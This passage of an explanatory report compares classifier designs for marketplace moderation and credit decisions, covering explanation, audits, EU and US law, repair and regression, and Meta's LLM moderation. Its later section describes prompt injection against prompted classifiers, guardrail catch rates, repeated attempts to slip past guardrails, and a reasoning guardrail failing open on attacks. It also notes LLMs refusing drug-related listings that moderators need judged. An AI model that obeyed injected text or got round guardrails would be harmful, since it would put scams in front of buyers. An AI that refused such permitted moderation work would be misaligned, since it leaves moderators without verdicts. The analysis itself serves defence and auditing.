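| Either of two code words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Any of three code words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Both of two code words | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

KernelSHAP found the right words under every rule, but a list of words does not show how the rule combines them. The same two words top the list whether the rule requires either word or both. If "WhatsApp" and "discount" head the list for a blocked listing, the seller cannot tell whether deleting one of them would be enough. Delaunay asked Gemma4-31B to predict the decisions of the small model Tev1-0.8B on 55 test notes. It was right 80% of the time, both with no explanation and with word scores, and 98% of the time when the explanation also stated whether pairs of words could replace each other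 or had to occur together. Of the other three predicting models, one improved by a similar amount and two hardly improved.

Explanations are harder to judge on natural text because nobody knows the true reason for a verdict. On invented emergency notes, between 40% and 58% of the top-ranked words came from the sentences that contained the medical signs, depending on the model. When two ordinary LLMs listed the words behind their own verdicts, the figures were 45% and 53%. These percentages measure how well each explanation matches what a clinician would point to, which is not necessarily what the model used.

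Delaunay's results support Rudin's claim that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the sums of KernelSHAP's word scores accounted for a median of under 3% of the variation in the model's probabilities. LIME and SHAP also work by removing words, which can produce text unlike anything the model normally sees. Delaunay cites earlier work showing that a dishonest developer can hide a classifier's bias from both methods.

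Time and money are no longer much of an obstacle to computing explanations. A full KernelSHAP explanation took 13 to 54 seconds on five of the decision models, using one consumer graphics card. Sending Jev 512 versions of a 200-token request would cost less than half a cent. However, Jev's rounding to two decimals would hide or distort differences as small as those in the stroke example.

### Audits from outside

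An auditor who cannot explain individual verdicts can still measure how a classifier treats people by using matched pairs, as in the question to GPT-5.2 with the sexes swapped. The marketplace's auditor could take 500 listings, change only the seller's name from a local one to a foreign one, and compare the verdicts. The auditor also has to resubmit the unaltered listings, because hosted models change some labels when they receive an identical request. If 14 verdicts differ, an even split between the two directions looks like noise, but noise would be a poor explanation if 12 listings were flagged only with the foreign name and two only with the local one.

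Changing only the name on a listing will not reveal a proxy such as verification or unusual phrasing, because the proxy stays the same in both versions. To detect its effect, the auditor has to compare error rates between real groups. The marketplace wrongly flags 70 of 9,800 honest listings, or 0.7%. Suppose recent immigrants posted 1,960 of these and received 28 of the false flags, while other sellers posted 7,840 and received 42. The rates are then 1.4% and 0.5%, so an honest immigrant is nearly three times as likely to lose a listing. This comparison does not show which feature is responsible, and in Rudin's account, ProPublica made the mistake of drawing that further conclusion.

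To calculate either rate, an auditor needs reference labels that show which listings were honest. The sample also has to include listings that the classifier let through. An auditor who sees only the 250 flagged listings can calculate precision but cannot find the 20 violations that the classifier missed.

The marketplace may not know which of its sellers are immigrants, and privacy law restricts the collection of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The EU relaxed its rules in July 2026 through an amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, that adds Article 4a to the EU AI Act. The article exceptionally allows companies to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data would not be sufficient, restrict access, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

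These tests work on every design because they need only inputs and outputs, provided that the auditor has access and the version stays fixed. Willison notes that running thousands of experimental prompts on Jev costs a few cents. But a journalist who tests Jev directly is not testing the marketplace's filter, which has its own question, options and threshold. Only the marketplace can give access to the filter.

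### What to record

For an individual complaint, the auditor depends on what the marketplace stored at the time. Every record needs the listing as it was, the threshold, the verdict and the action that followed. The rest depends on the design:

| Design | Also store | What an auditor can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list or small logistic regression | Feature values; version of the rules or weights | Repeat the calculation by hand |
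| Fine-tuned encoder | Score; weights; software version | Rerun the case and remove words |
| Prompted classifier | Full prompt; model version and settings; written reason | Read the policy; rerun the case while the vendor offers that version |
| Decision model | Question; options in order; model version; all probabilities | Rerun the case and remove words, also only while the version exists if the vendor hosts it |

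Storing the inputs matters even when nobody can interpret the model, because the inputs may contain errors. Rudin reports that typing errors are common in COMPAS questionnaires and have sometimes determined bail decisions. If each of the 130 entries had a 1% chance of error, about 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one. A defendant who can see the stored answers can correct a wrong one without understanding the model.

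### What the law requires

In the United States, the duty to give reasons is clearest for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an application. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, those reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. A lender would therefore have a legal problem if it gave an LLM's plausible explanation that misstated the factors behind the decision, or if it gave only a decision model's probability as the reason.

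Guidance for banks on managing their models is weaker and leaves out many of the designs compared here. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced a 2011 framework. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

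The new text covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a logistic regression or an encoder that scores loans. It excludes simple rule-based software and generative AI, which it describes as too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore doesn't cover a prompted LLM that sorts loan applications, even though it covers a far more readable regression for the same job. The agencies leave the controls for excluded tools to each bank's risk management. Jev appeared five months later, and it is unclear whether the agencies would count a decision model as generative. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were planning to ask for comments on generative and agentic AI.

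The guidance recommends that banks understand a vendor model's design and development data and monitor its results, even if the vendor withholds the code. Jev's architecture and training data are unpublished, so a bank could monitor the model's results but would need further disclosure from TypeSafe to understand the design and development data.

The EU AI Act contains binding duties, but the main ones on records do not apply yet. They concern the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III, which include employment and credit assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Companies that use such systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the copy of the Act on Springlex, and the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* gives the same minimum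 for providers. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses.

The Act covers a high-risk system already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly, so many existing systems may remain exempt for longer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For a classifier built on a hosted LLM, it is unclear whether moving to the vendor's next model would count as a significant change.

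Article 86 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, also gives people the right to ask the organisation that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The right covers most Annex III uses, but it applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

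It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on that wording the right already applies. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and most of the provisions that define such systems start only on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses.

Article 86 does not prescribe a type of model or require access to its weights. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant who receives the calculation of a small regression can dispute a wrong input or an unfair weight, whereas an LLM's written reason may lead them to base their appeal on something that had no effect on the decision.

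## Correction: how an error is repaired and what the repair breaks

Suppose an unverified seller writes "never pay outside the site" and adds a link to the site's safety advice. The logistic regression described earlier finds the phrase "pay outside" and a link, scores the listing 0.62 and flags it, although the seller was warning buyers not to pay outside the site. A moderator can restore the listing in a minute, but a seller who wins an appeal also expects the marketplace to stop making the same mistake. Repairing the classifier is harder, because any change also affects other listings, including some that it now classifies correctly.

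### Repairing one false alarm

In the regression, a developer can add a feature for "never" or "don't" among the five words before the phrase and give it a weight of −3. The listing's total falls from 0.5 to −2.5, and its score falls from 0.62 to 0.08. The new feature is 0 for every listing without that pattern, so those listings' scores can't change. The developer can search the archive for the pattern and read every match. One match might contain "you'll never regret it if you pay outside the site", which the repair would wrongly let through.

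Changing an existing weight is riskier. If the developer lowered the weight of "pay outside" from 3 to 2, the warning would score 0.38 and go online, but so would every other listing, because the model flagged only one of the eight cases, the one that combined the phrase, a link and an unverified seller.

A fine-tuned encoder has no weight for "never" that a developer could edit, so the developer has to collect similar warnings, label them "ordinary" and retrain. One new example among thousands would probably have little effect, so the developer may need to find or write several dozen. Retraining can change every weight, so it can change the verdict on any text.

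With a prompted classifier, an employee who cannot program can add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Listings that warn buyers not to pay outside the site are allowed." The LLM can apply it to wordings that nobody listed, such as "please keep all payments on here". A scammer might exploit it by writing "Never pay strangers outside the site. Text me first and I'll send my bank details." The new sentence is also in the prompt when the LLM classifies all the other listings, so the edit may change verdicts on unrelated ones, as other changes of wording do.

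*Case as Judge* proposes a narrower repair. Its system stores labelled past cases, and each one that is similar enough to a new item counts as one vote for its own label. To correct an error, the marketplace would relabel a stored case or add one, which affects only similar listings. This works only if the system can distinguish listings that have similar wording but different meanings. If it treats "never pay outside the site" and "pay outside the site" as nearly identical, a stored warning labelled as allowed will also count as a vote to allow scams.

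Sometimes the classifier lacks the information it needs. If a program cuts listings into short pieces, the model may receive only "pay outside the site". Rewording the prompt won't fix this; an engineer has to send the whole sentence. In a system that Meta uses to classify its own data, adding context helped more than editing the prompt.

Moving the threshold is the quickest but least precise repair. In the original regression, the warning has the same features as a real request with a link, so both score 0.62 and no threshold can separate them.

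The times in this table are rough estimates for a small team:

| Repair | Who can make it | Time | Verdicts that may change | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rule or feature | Developer | Hours | Items that match it | Read the matches in the archive |
| Relabel and retrain an encoder | Labellers and an engineer | Days | Any | Compare old and new verdicts on a large sample |
| Edit a prompt | Anyone who knows the policy | Minutes, plus testing | Any | Compare verdicts, and repeat the old prompt to measure noise |
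| Supply missing context | Engineer who controls the input | Hours to weeks | Items whose input changes | Compare verdicts on those items |
| Move the threshold | Operator | Seconds | Items that score between the old and new thresholds | Read a sample of those items |

### Counting what a repair breaks

A negative flip is an item that the old classifier got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of such items divided by the number of all items tested. Suppose a repair raises accuracy on 1,000 items from 90% to 91%:

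| | Right after the repair | Wrong after the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The repair fixed 40 errors and made 30 new ones, so the negative flip rate is 30 / 1,000 = 3%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) instead divides the 30 new errors by the 900 items that were right before the repair, which gives 3.3%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides the negative flip rate by the new error rate. This gives 3% / 9%, so the repair introduced a third of the remaining errors.

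The same gain of one percentage point could also come from fixing ten errors and adding none, or from fixing all 100 old errors and adding 90 new ones.

The marketplace can count flips without labelling a large test set. It runs the old and new classifiers on 10,000 recent listings and has a moderator read only those on which they disagree, since the rest cannot contain a flip. If the classifiers disagree on 80 listings and the moderator finds the new verdict right on 50, the repair fixed 50 errors and introduced 30 new ones. With a hosted LLM, the marketplace should also run the old prompt twice, so that it does not blame the edit for ordinary variation between runs.

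Developers also keep regression tests, which are labelled cases that they rerun after every change to catch new errors. In ordinary software, one failed test means that something broke, but a single changed answer from an LLM may be noise. An overall average can also hide a real decline in one kind of case. *CASPER* (2026) builds on an earlier recommendation to test "slices", or groups of related cases. The marketplace could keep one slice of warnings against outside payment and another of gift-card requests. The slices need to be fairly large, because even if none of 200 cases flips from right to wrong, the actual rate of such flips could still be about 1.5%, or 150 new errors in 10,000 listings.

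### What tests of repairs have found

Retraining often causes negative flips, where the new model misclassifies inputs the old one got right. According to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), the obvious method, training the pretrained model afresh on the old and new examples together, gives a more accurate model but a high negative flip rate. The paper proposes blending the new weights with the old ones to reduce it. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), which tested image classifiers, reports that flips are most likely when developers add categories, so a marketplace that trains its encoder to recognise counterfeits should recheck the encoder's verdicts on payment.

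*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists other remedies from earlier research. Developers can train the new model to imitate the old one, combine several models, or keep the old model running and choose between the old and new models for each item. The first remedy is possible only for those who can train the model. Customers of a hosted LLM can keep the old version running only while the vendor offers it.

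When a vendor upgrades an LLM, some verdicts that were correct can become wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no signal, among those available when the model runs, that universally predicts which ones. Customers therefore have to compare the two versions on their own items to learn which verdicts to recheck.

Changing how questions are grouped in a request can also make many correct answers wrong. In the contract test described earlier, asking about the 17 statements one at a time instead of together produced a negative flip rate of 7.5%, although accuracy hardly changed.

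*From Tool to Teammate* (2026) describes how such damage arose when coding agents revised prompts for an LLM that labelled dialogue between students and a tutor. One revision overemphasized a rule, and the LLM began to label real requests for help as "Other". The agent noticed and partly undid the change, which brought kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, back to 0.85. In another case, an agent shortened the prompt to save money, which made the answer format unstable. The paper recommends testing after every revision.

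When an LLM diagnoses errors as well as repairing them, it can break more than it fixes. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) tested repairs to LLMs' translations of problems into formal languages. When an LLM diagnosed the errors, the repairs broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct translations (11.8%), more than they fixed. When a program with fixed rules diagnosed them, the repairs broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%). This suggests that a developer should identify the faulty rule or feature before asking an LLM to rewrite it, although translating into formal logic is a different task from sorting listings.

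Readable rules lose some of their advantage if an LLM maintains them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents long series of requests to change software. Depending on the model, 37% to 55% of first failures came from breaking existing behaviour. These shares are approximate because an LLM assigned the causes. In most of these cases, the agent broke something it had added for an earlier request. A coding agent that adds an exception to the marketplace's rule list after every complaint could likewise undo the third exception while writing the twentieth. Keeping each complaint as a regression test would expose this.

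### When the policy changes

LLMs have the greatest advantage when verdicts become wrong because the policy has changed. In the earlier example of bank transfers for used cars, an employee only has to add a sentence to the prompt, whereas the owner of an encoder may have to find and relabel hundreds of old car listings and then retrain the model.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes posts that use a juice-box emoji as code for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A policy writer who learns of a new code like this can explain it in a language model's prompt the same day, whereas an encoder needs training examples.

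This advantage depends on the model following the text it receives, and some LLMs hardly do. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) scores models on "steerability", or how faithfully they apply the customer's own criteria. GPT-5.4 scored 0.777, Jev 0.622 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.516, while Llama Guard 4, Meta's moderation model, scored 0.045. Zentropi designed the benchmark and sells a model that came second with 0.766, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, but the gap between Llama Guard 4 and the rest is too large to dismiss. If a marketplace with its own rules used such a model, rewriting the policy would do about as little to correct its errors as it would to correct an encoder's.

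Training can teach a model to follow new policies. *CoPE* (2025) describes "Contradictory Example Training", which aims to make a model interpret the policy in front of it instead of memorising one. The documentation for a later version, *CoPE-B-A4B*, reports tests on policies and content absent from the training data, which is the right way to test this ability. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), however, tested existing image filters with 28 policy variants and found that they "remain brittle under policy shift".

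Long policies are harder to follow. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) tested AI agents on office work under company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, with the rules and thresholds altered for every task. The best of 30 configurations met all the requirements in 36.2% of trials. Agents could meet most requirements and still have a low pass rate, because each task had about 13. An agent with a 92% chance of meeting each one independently would pass about 35% of trials. The agents also had to carry out many steps, whereas a classifier only has to choose a label. But classifiers could make some of the same mistakes, such as letting a plausible request in the material override the policy.

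Musubi, a moderation company, built PolicyLM-1.7B to handle changing policies. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes it as a decision model that reads a platform's policy and returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of several categories, fast enough for live chat. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* page says an earlier version accepts new category names and short rules without retraining. Both describe the interface, but the launch announcement, which Musubi wrote with the nonprofit ROOST, gives no error rates and doesn't measure how often verdicts change correctly after a policy edit. Three weeks later, ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026) invited moderators to test PolicyLM and other models on their own rules, and still treated ambiguous rules as an open question.

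The marketplace needs labelled examples for testing even when it needs no training set. Zentropi's *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (2026) presents a tool that writes many versions of a policy, tests each against a customer's labelled examples and keeps the best. This makes prompt editing more systematic, but a version can score best partly by luck, and trying more versions makes that more likely. The customer should test the chosen version on examples that the tool has not used.

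### Meta's move to LLM moderation

The largest test of LLM moderation is at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over several years, once they consistently performed better than its existing methods. By June the plan had apparently accelerated. According to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, LLMs had already replaced half of all human review requests, and the share would reach 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, gives a broader target of 90% for review in general, including ads. In both accounts, LLMs mostly replace human reviewers, so Meta's experience is weaker evidence on whether an LLM is better than a dedicated classifier.

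Meta says that its LLMs make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. It has not published the test data, so outsiders cannot check either figure. Even if both are correct, neither measures how often the LLMs misjudge posts that people judged correctly. If reviewers made 100 mistakes on a test, the LLMs would make 87, but all 87 could be on posts that the reviewers had judged correctly.

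The company's published error rate is no more helpful, because it does not show what share of removals were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that less than 0.1% of content on Facebook and Instagram was removed wrongly. That is a share of everything people posted, which is hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. The figure also covers late 2025, before the wider rollout, and a bug briefly more than doubled false positives during that period.

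The critics' evidence is limited too. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, quotes employees as saying the automated tools remove legitimate posts and miss nuance, especially outside English. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. These counts do not show how many takedowns were wrong, how many involved an LLM, or whether more people had started reporting them. Meta denies political bias and says users can appeal.

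According to heise's summary, Meta's LLMs learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so a change of policy can make some of their training data wrong, as it would for an encoder. Meta also told employees to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, according to the same summary. Any earlier tests of how a policy edit affects Gemini's verdicts would have to be repeated on Muse Spark.

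Better evidence may come from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced an inquiry on 1 October and asked for comments on how LLMs compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, how to audit them, and how appeals should work. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's system. It has not yet published its report, and the announcement contains no measurements.

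### Matching the repair to the error

A prompt edit works best when people can state the correction in a sentence, such as an exception for used cars. It does less for errors spread over many subtle cases, and Gibson and Elmalaha suggest that no instructions are detailed enough to prevent every lapse. On Airbnb's task, a 2,700-word prompt raised hosted LLMs' scores by only one to three points. GPT-6.1 Sol started at an F1 of 0.88, so three points would close a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. But the longer prompt also raised the cost of the frontier models by 20% to 40% and quadrupled Jev's.

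Retraining suits those subtle cases if people can label them consistently, even if they cannot explain the rule. It is a poor way to fix a single complaint because it is slow and can affect any verdict. A rule or a readable feature repairs one known pattern precisely, and the developer can list every verdict it changes, but it will miss the next seller who words the warning differently.

Moving the threshold is a suitable fix when a classifier makes too many errors of one kind overall and its owner can accept more of the other kind.

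Some errors come from the underlying model, and customers may be unable to repair them. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, reports that decision models built on Alibaba's Qwen were more likely to restrict a request just because it concerned China. The security company Hirundo adjusted the weights of 17 such models and says this reduced the bias by 46% to 82%, with no model losing more than one percentage point of accuracy on 110,520 requests. One percentage point is about 1,100 requests, and the number of newly wrong verdicts could be higher because Hirundo's figure is a net change. Anyone who runs one of these open models can install the patch and count the verdicts that change on their own traffic, but a customer of a closed model such as Jev has to wait for the vendor to change the weights.

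## Safety under attack, breakdown and shared error

A scammer, unlike the seller who warned buyers not to pay outside the site, wants to fool the classifier. If the marketplace blocks a scam listing, the scammer can change the text and post it again, and needs only one version to get through.

### Instructions hidden in the input

A sentence in the listing that addresses a prompted classifier can change the verdict, which security researchers call prompt injection. The LLM processes the policy and the listing as one sequence of tokens, with the same calculation for all of them, and nothing in that calculation guarantees that the listing will count only as evidence. This is true even if the developer puts markers around the listing and tells the LLM to treat everything between them as material to classify. Restricting the LLM to the allowed labels doesn't prevent prompt injection either, because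 "ordinary" is one of those labels.

Decision models are also vulnerable to hostile text in the input, even though the caller sends the item and the questions in separate fields. Delaunay cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues in which such text systematically changed the answers of decision models inside AI agents. These models route requests, moderate content and authorise actions, so a wrong label can lead the agent to take the wrong action.

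A logistic regression or a fine-tuned encoder has no instructions for a scammer to override. Its only input is the item, so a sentence telling it to answer "ordinary" only adds words to the calculation. Scammers can still mislead it with spelling or phrasing that it did not learn. The regression described earlier, for example, can miss a request that avoids the phrase "pay outside". An encoder handles new wording better because of its pretraining, but nobody can list in advance the phrasings it will miss.

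General models also lose accuracy when the text contains typos. When Delaunay put random typos into 20% of the content words, accuracy fell by 3 to 11 percentage points. Adding a neutral sentence, or removing capitals and punctuation, changed accuracy by at most 4 points. An attacker who chose the changes deliberately could lower accuracy more than random typos do.

Model size also matters when a sentence contains a statement without asserting it. For example, "If the buyer paid, the seller left" does not say that the buyer paid. On sentence pairs with this kind of trap, the two decision models with fewer than a billion parameters were right only 16% to 21% of the time. The models with at least three billion parameters avoided this collapse and scored 89% to 94% on the whole test, which also included easier pairs. A small model might similarly flag "If you pay outside the site, you lose your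 protection" as a request for outside payment.

### Classifiers that look for attacks

Many developers put a separate classifier, often called a guardrail, in front of an LLM to catch hostile messages. Delaunay tested decision models and ordinary LLMs in this role on 150 attacks and 150 harmless messages. Half of the harmless messages contained suspicious terms such as "password" or "system prompt". These are some of the results at the default threshold of 0.5:

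| Model and method | Attacks caught | Median time per message |
|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B, decision model | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Laya, decision model built on an encoder | 61% | 0.06 s |
| Clef-Flash-9B, decision model | 82% | 0.06 s |
| Clef-27B, decision model | 96% | 0.82 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, label probability | 52% | 0.11 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, written reasoning | 55% | 28.6 s |
| Gemma4-8B, label probability | 67% | 0.08 s |
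| Gemma4-8B, written reasoning | 83% | 51.9 s |

Gemma4-8B's time for written reasoning falls to 9.3 seconds when the whole model runs on the graphics card. Tuning the threshold shrinks the differences between the larger models, as the earlier comparison of Tev1-4B and Qwen3.5-4B showed. Even after tuning, Tev1-0.8B caught only 23% of attacks.

None of the models with at least three billion parameters raised a false alarm at the default threshold. But the test used only 150 harmless messages, so the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. At that rate, the marketplace would wrongly flag about 235 of its 9,800 honest listings.

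The attacks in this test were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can learn from each failure. Repeated attempts help even an attacker who learns nothing. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of getting past the best guardrail in the table, 17 attempts give about a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. The marketplace can reduce that chance by limiting how often a blocked seller can post, whatever classifier it uses.

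Buyers have few neutral comparisons of guardrails. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, there is no common standard for evaluating them. The firm ran an exploratory comparison in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, although it describes the analysis as independent. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with guardrails from Red Hat and appears on Red Hat's own site. A company that tests its own products chooses the datasets, thresholds and competitors, so buyers need to repeat such tests on their own traffic.

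### When the classifier gives no answer

A classifier sometimes returns no usable label, so the developer has to decide in advance whether the system will then let the item through (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

Prompted classifiers have the most ways to break down. The LLM may refuse to discuss a listing that mentions drugs or abuse, although moderators need verdicts on those listings. It may write a sentence instead of the label the program requires. If it reasons in writing first, it may reach the developer's limit on output tokens before it gives a verdict. Label-probability readouts and decision models avoid these problems because they write no answer, but any hosted model can time out or go offline. An encoder on the marketplace's own servers does not depend on a provider, although those servers can fail too.

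A provider may also limit the number of requests. When *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Perplexity's decision model, Decider, the limit was 10 requests per second, or 600 a minute. Airbnb's filter runs thousands of times a minute. A company with that much traffic would need a higher limit or a rule for handling items over the limit.

Malformed answers can be rare. Kohli (2026) collected verdicts from nine LLMs for *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and fewer than 0.1% of them were unreadable. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, produced 21 of the 28 unreadable answers. A rate of 0.1% would still leave about ten of every 10,000 of the marketplace's listings without a verdict.

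Outages affect many more items at once. If the marketplace receives 10,000 listings a day, about 417 arrive in an hour, and about eight of those break the rules. Failing open for an hour publishes the eight violations, while failing closed delays about 409 legitimate listings. A marketplace might reasonably prefer to fail open, especially if it can screen the listings once the model is back. A system that authorises bank transfers cannot undo its mistakes so easily, so it has more reason to fail closed.

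This calculation assumes that breakdowns affect honest and dishonest items equally, and Delaunay found a case where they did not. Qwen3.5-4B had up to 2,048 tokens to reason about each message in the test of attacks. It often ran out, and almost always on attacks:

| Result | Attacks | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 83 | 146 |
| Wrong verdict | 8 | 0 |
| No verdict within the budget | 59 | 4 |

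The test counted a missing verdict as "harmless", so the guardrail failed open on 59 attacks. When Qwen3.5-4B gave a verdict, it was right 96.6% of the time. But with reasoning it caught only 55% of all the attacks, slightly more than the 52% it caught without reasoning, which took a small fraction of the time.

If the guardrail had failed closed, it would have stopped 142 of the 150 attacks (95%) and four of the harmless messages. But half of the test messages were attacks, whereas only 200 of the marketplace's 10,000 listings are violations. If the LLM ran out of budget on those listings at the same rates, it would give no verdict on about 79 of the violations and 261 of the 9,800 honest listings. Failing closed would then block mostly honest sellers (more than three quarters), so holding these 340 listings for a moderator would be fairer than rejecting them.

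Gemma4-8B also reasoned in writing but never ran out of tokens, so the finding does not apply to written reasoning in general. Qwen3.5-4B ran out on 39% to 48% of the inputs in three other tests without attacks, so the token budget was too small for that model. The decision models could not run out of tokens because their output length is fixed. They still missed attacks through ordinary errors, and Tev1-0.8B missed far more than Qwen3.5-4B did.

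Operators can easily miss breakdowns when they look at their own statistics. If the program records a missing verdict as "ordinary", recall falls without any visible error and precision stays the same. Operators can expose the problem by recording "no verdict" as a separate result or by counting every item in the accuracy figure. Judged only on the answers it finished, Qwen3.5-4B scored 96.6% and would have looked like an excellent guardrail.

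### When the checks share their mistakes

Suppose the marketplace has an LLM screen the listings, a second model check those that the first let through, and a third decide appeals. A violation goes online only if both of the first two models miss it. If each misses 10% of violations and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%, or two of the 200. If the second model makes exactly the same errors as the first, they still miss 10%, or 20 of the 200, and the second check has achieved nothing. For the cases in between, the share that both miss is:

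P(both miss) = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share each model misses, and φ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for fully shared ones.

The same applies to appeals. An appeals model that shares all the screening model's errors would reject the appeals of all 70 honest sellers whose listings the marketplace wrongly flagged. An independent model with the same false alarm rate would probably reject at most one.

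Kohli measured φ for nine LLMs from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. If the errors of the marketplace's two checks were this correlated, both checks would miss 0.01 + 0.391 × 0.09 = 4.5% of violations, or nine of the 200.

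A standard formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Here k is the number of models. The nine LLMs therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones. At the same average correlation, adding more models could not raise this equivalent number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. For human annotators, the corresponding figure was 5.8.

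The majority verdict of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, as they did on 319 pairs, they were wrong on 29 (9%). Better vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

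Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because people disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the pairs. However, the difficulty of the pairs explained only 7% of the gap in the main analysis and 13.5% in a finer one. Developers have also replaced several of the nine models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models are more accurate, but their errors may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The correlation was substantial, and higher among the more accurate models. According to Kohli, the study covered more than 350 models, and on some benchmarks two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the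 time.

A decision model may be a weak check on an LLM because the two can make the same errors, even though they work very differently. Rao and Callison-Burch had Jev, Perplexity's Decider and three inexpensive LLMs grade texts such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies against written criteria. On the errors Jev made with the most confidence, the LLMs gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these LLMs therefore gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model, even with ideal thresholds.

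Part of this overlap may come from the written criteria. On six of the seven text sets with graded scales, Jev and all three LLMs gave lower marks on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human graders may have followed conventions the criteria did not state. If so, all the models lacked the same information, and asking another model could not supply it.

Delaunay's emergency notes provide a clearer example. The question was "Does the patient require immediate care?", and the right answer was yes only for the 100 patients who needed resuscitation. Tev1-4B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma4-8B also answered yes for all 100 patients in the next category, who were urgent but did not need resuscitation, so a majority vote among the three would have repeated all 100 errors. When Delaunay rewrote the question to exclude urgent cases explicitly, the three models stopped answering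 yes for them. Adding a second model with the same prompt therefore does not check whether the prompt is worded correctly.

Buying the models from different companies may not help much either, because they may derive from the same model family. Together AI's Tev1, Bespoke Labs' Nimble and Cloudflare's Clef all derive from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and Perplexity's Decider derives from Qwen3.8. The bias concerning China described earlier affected models from both Perplexity and Cloudflare. A marketplace could therefore buy its screening, checking and appeals models from three American companies and still have three models derived from Qwen.

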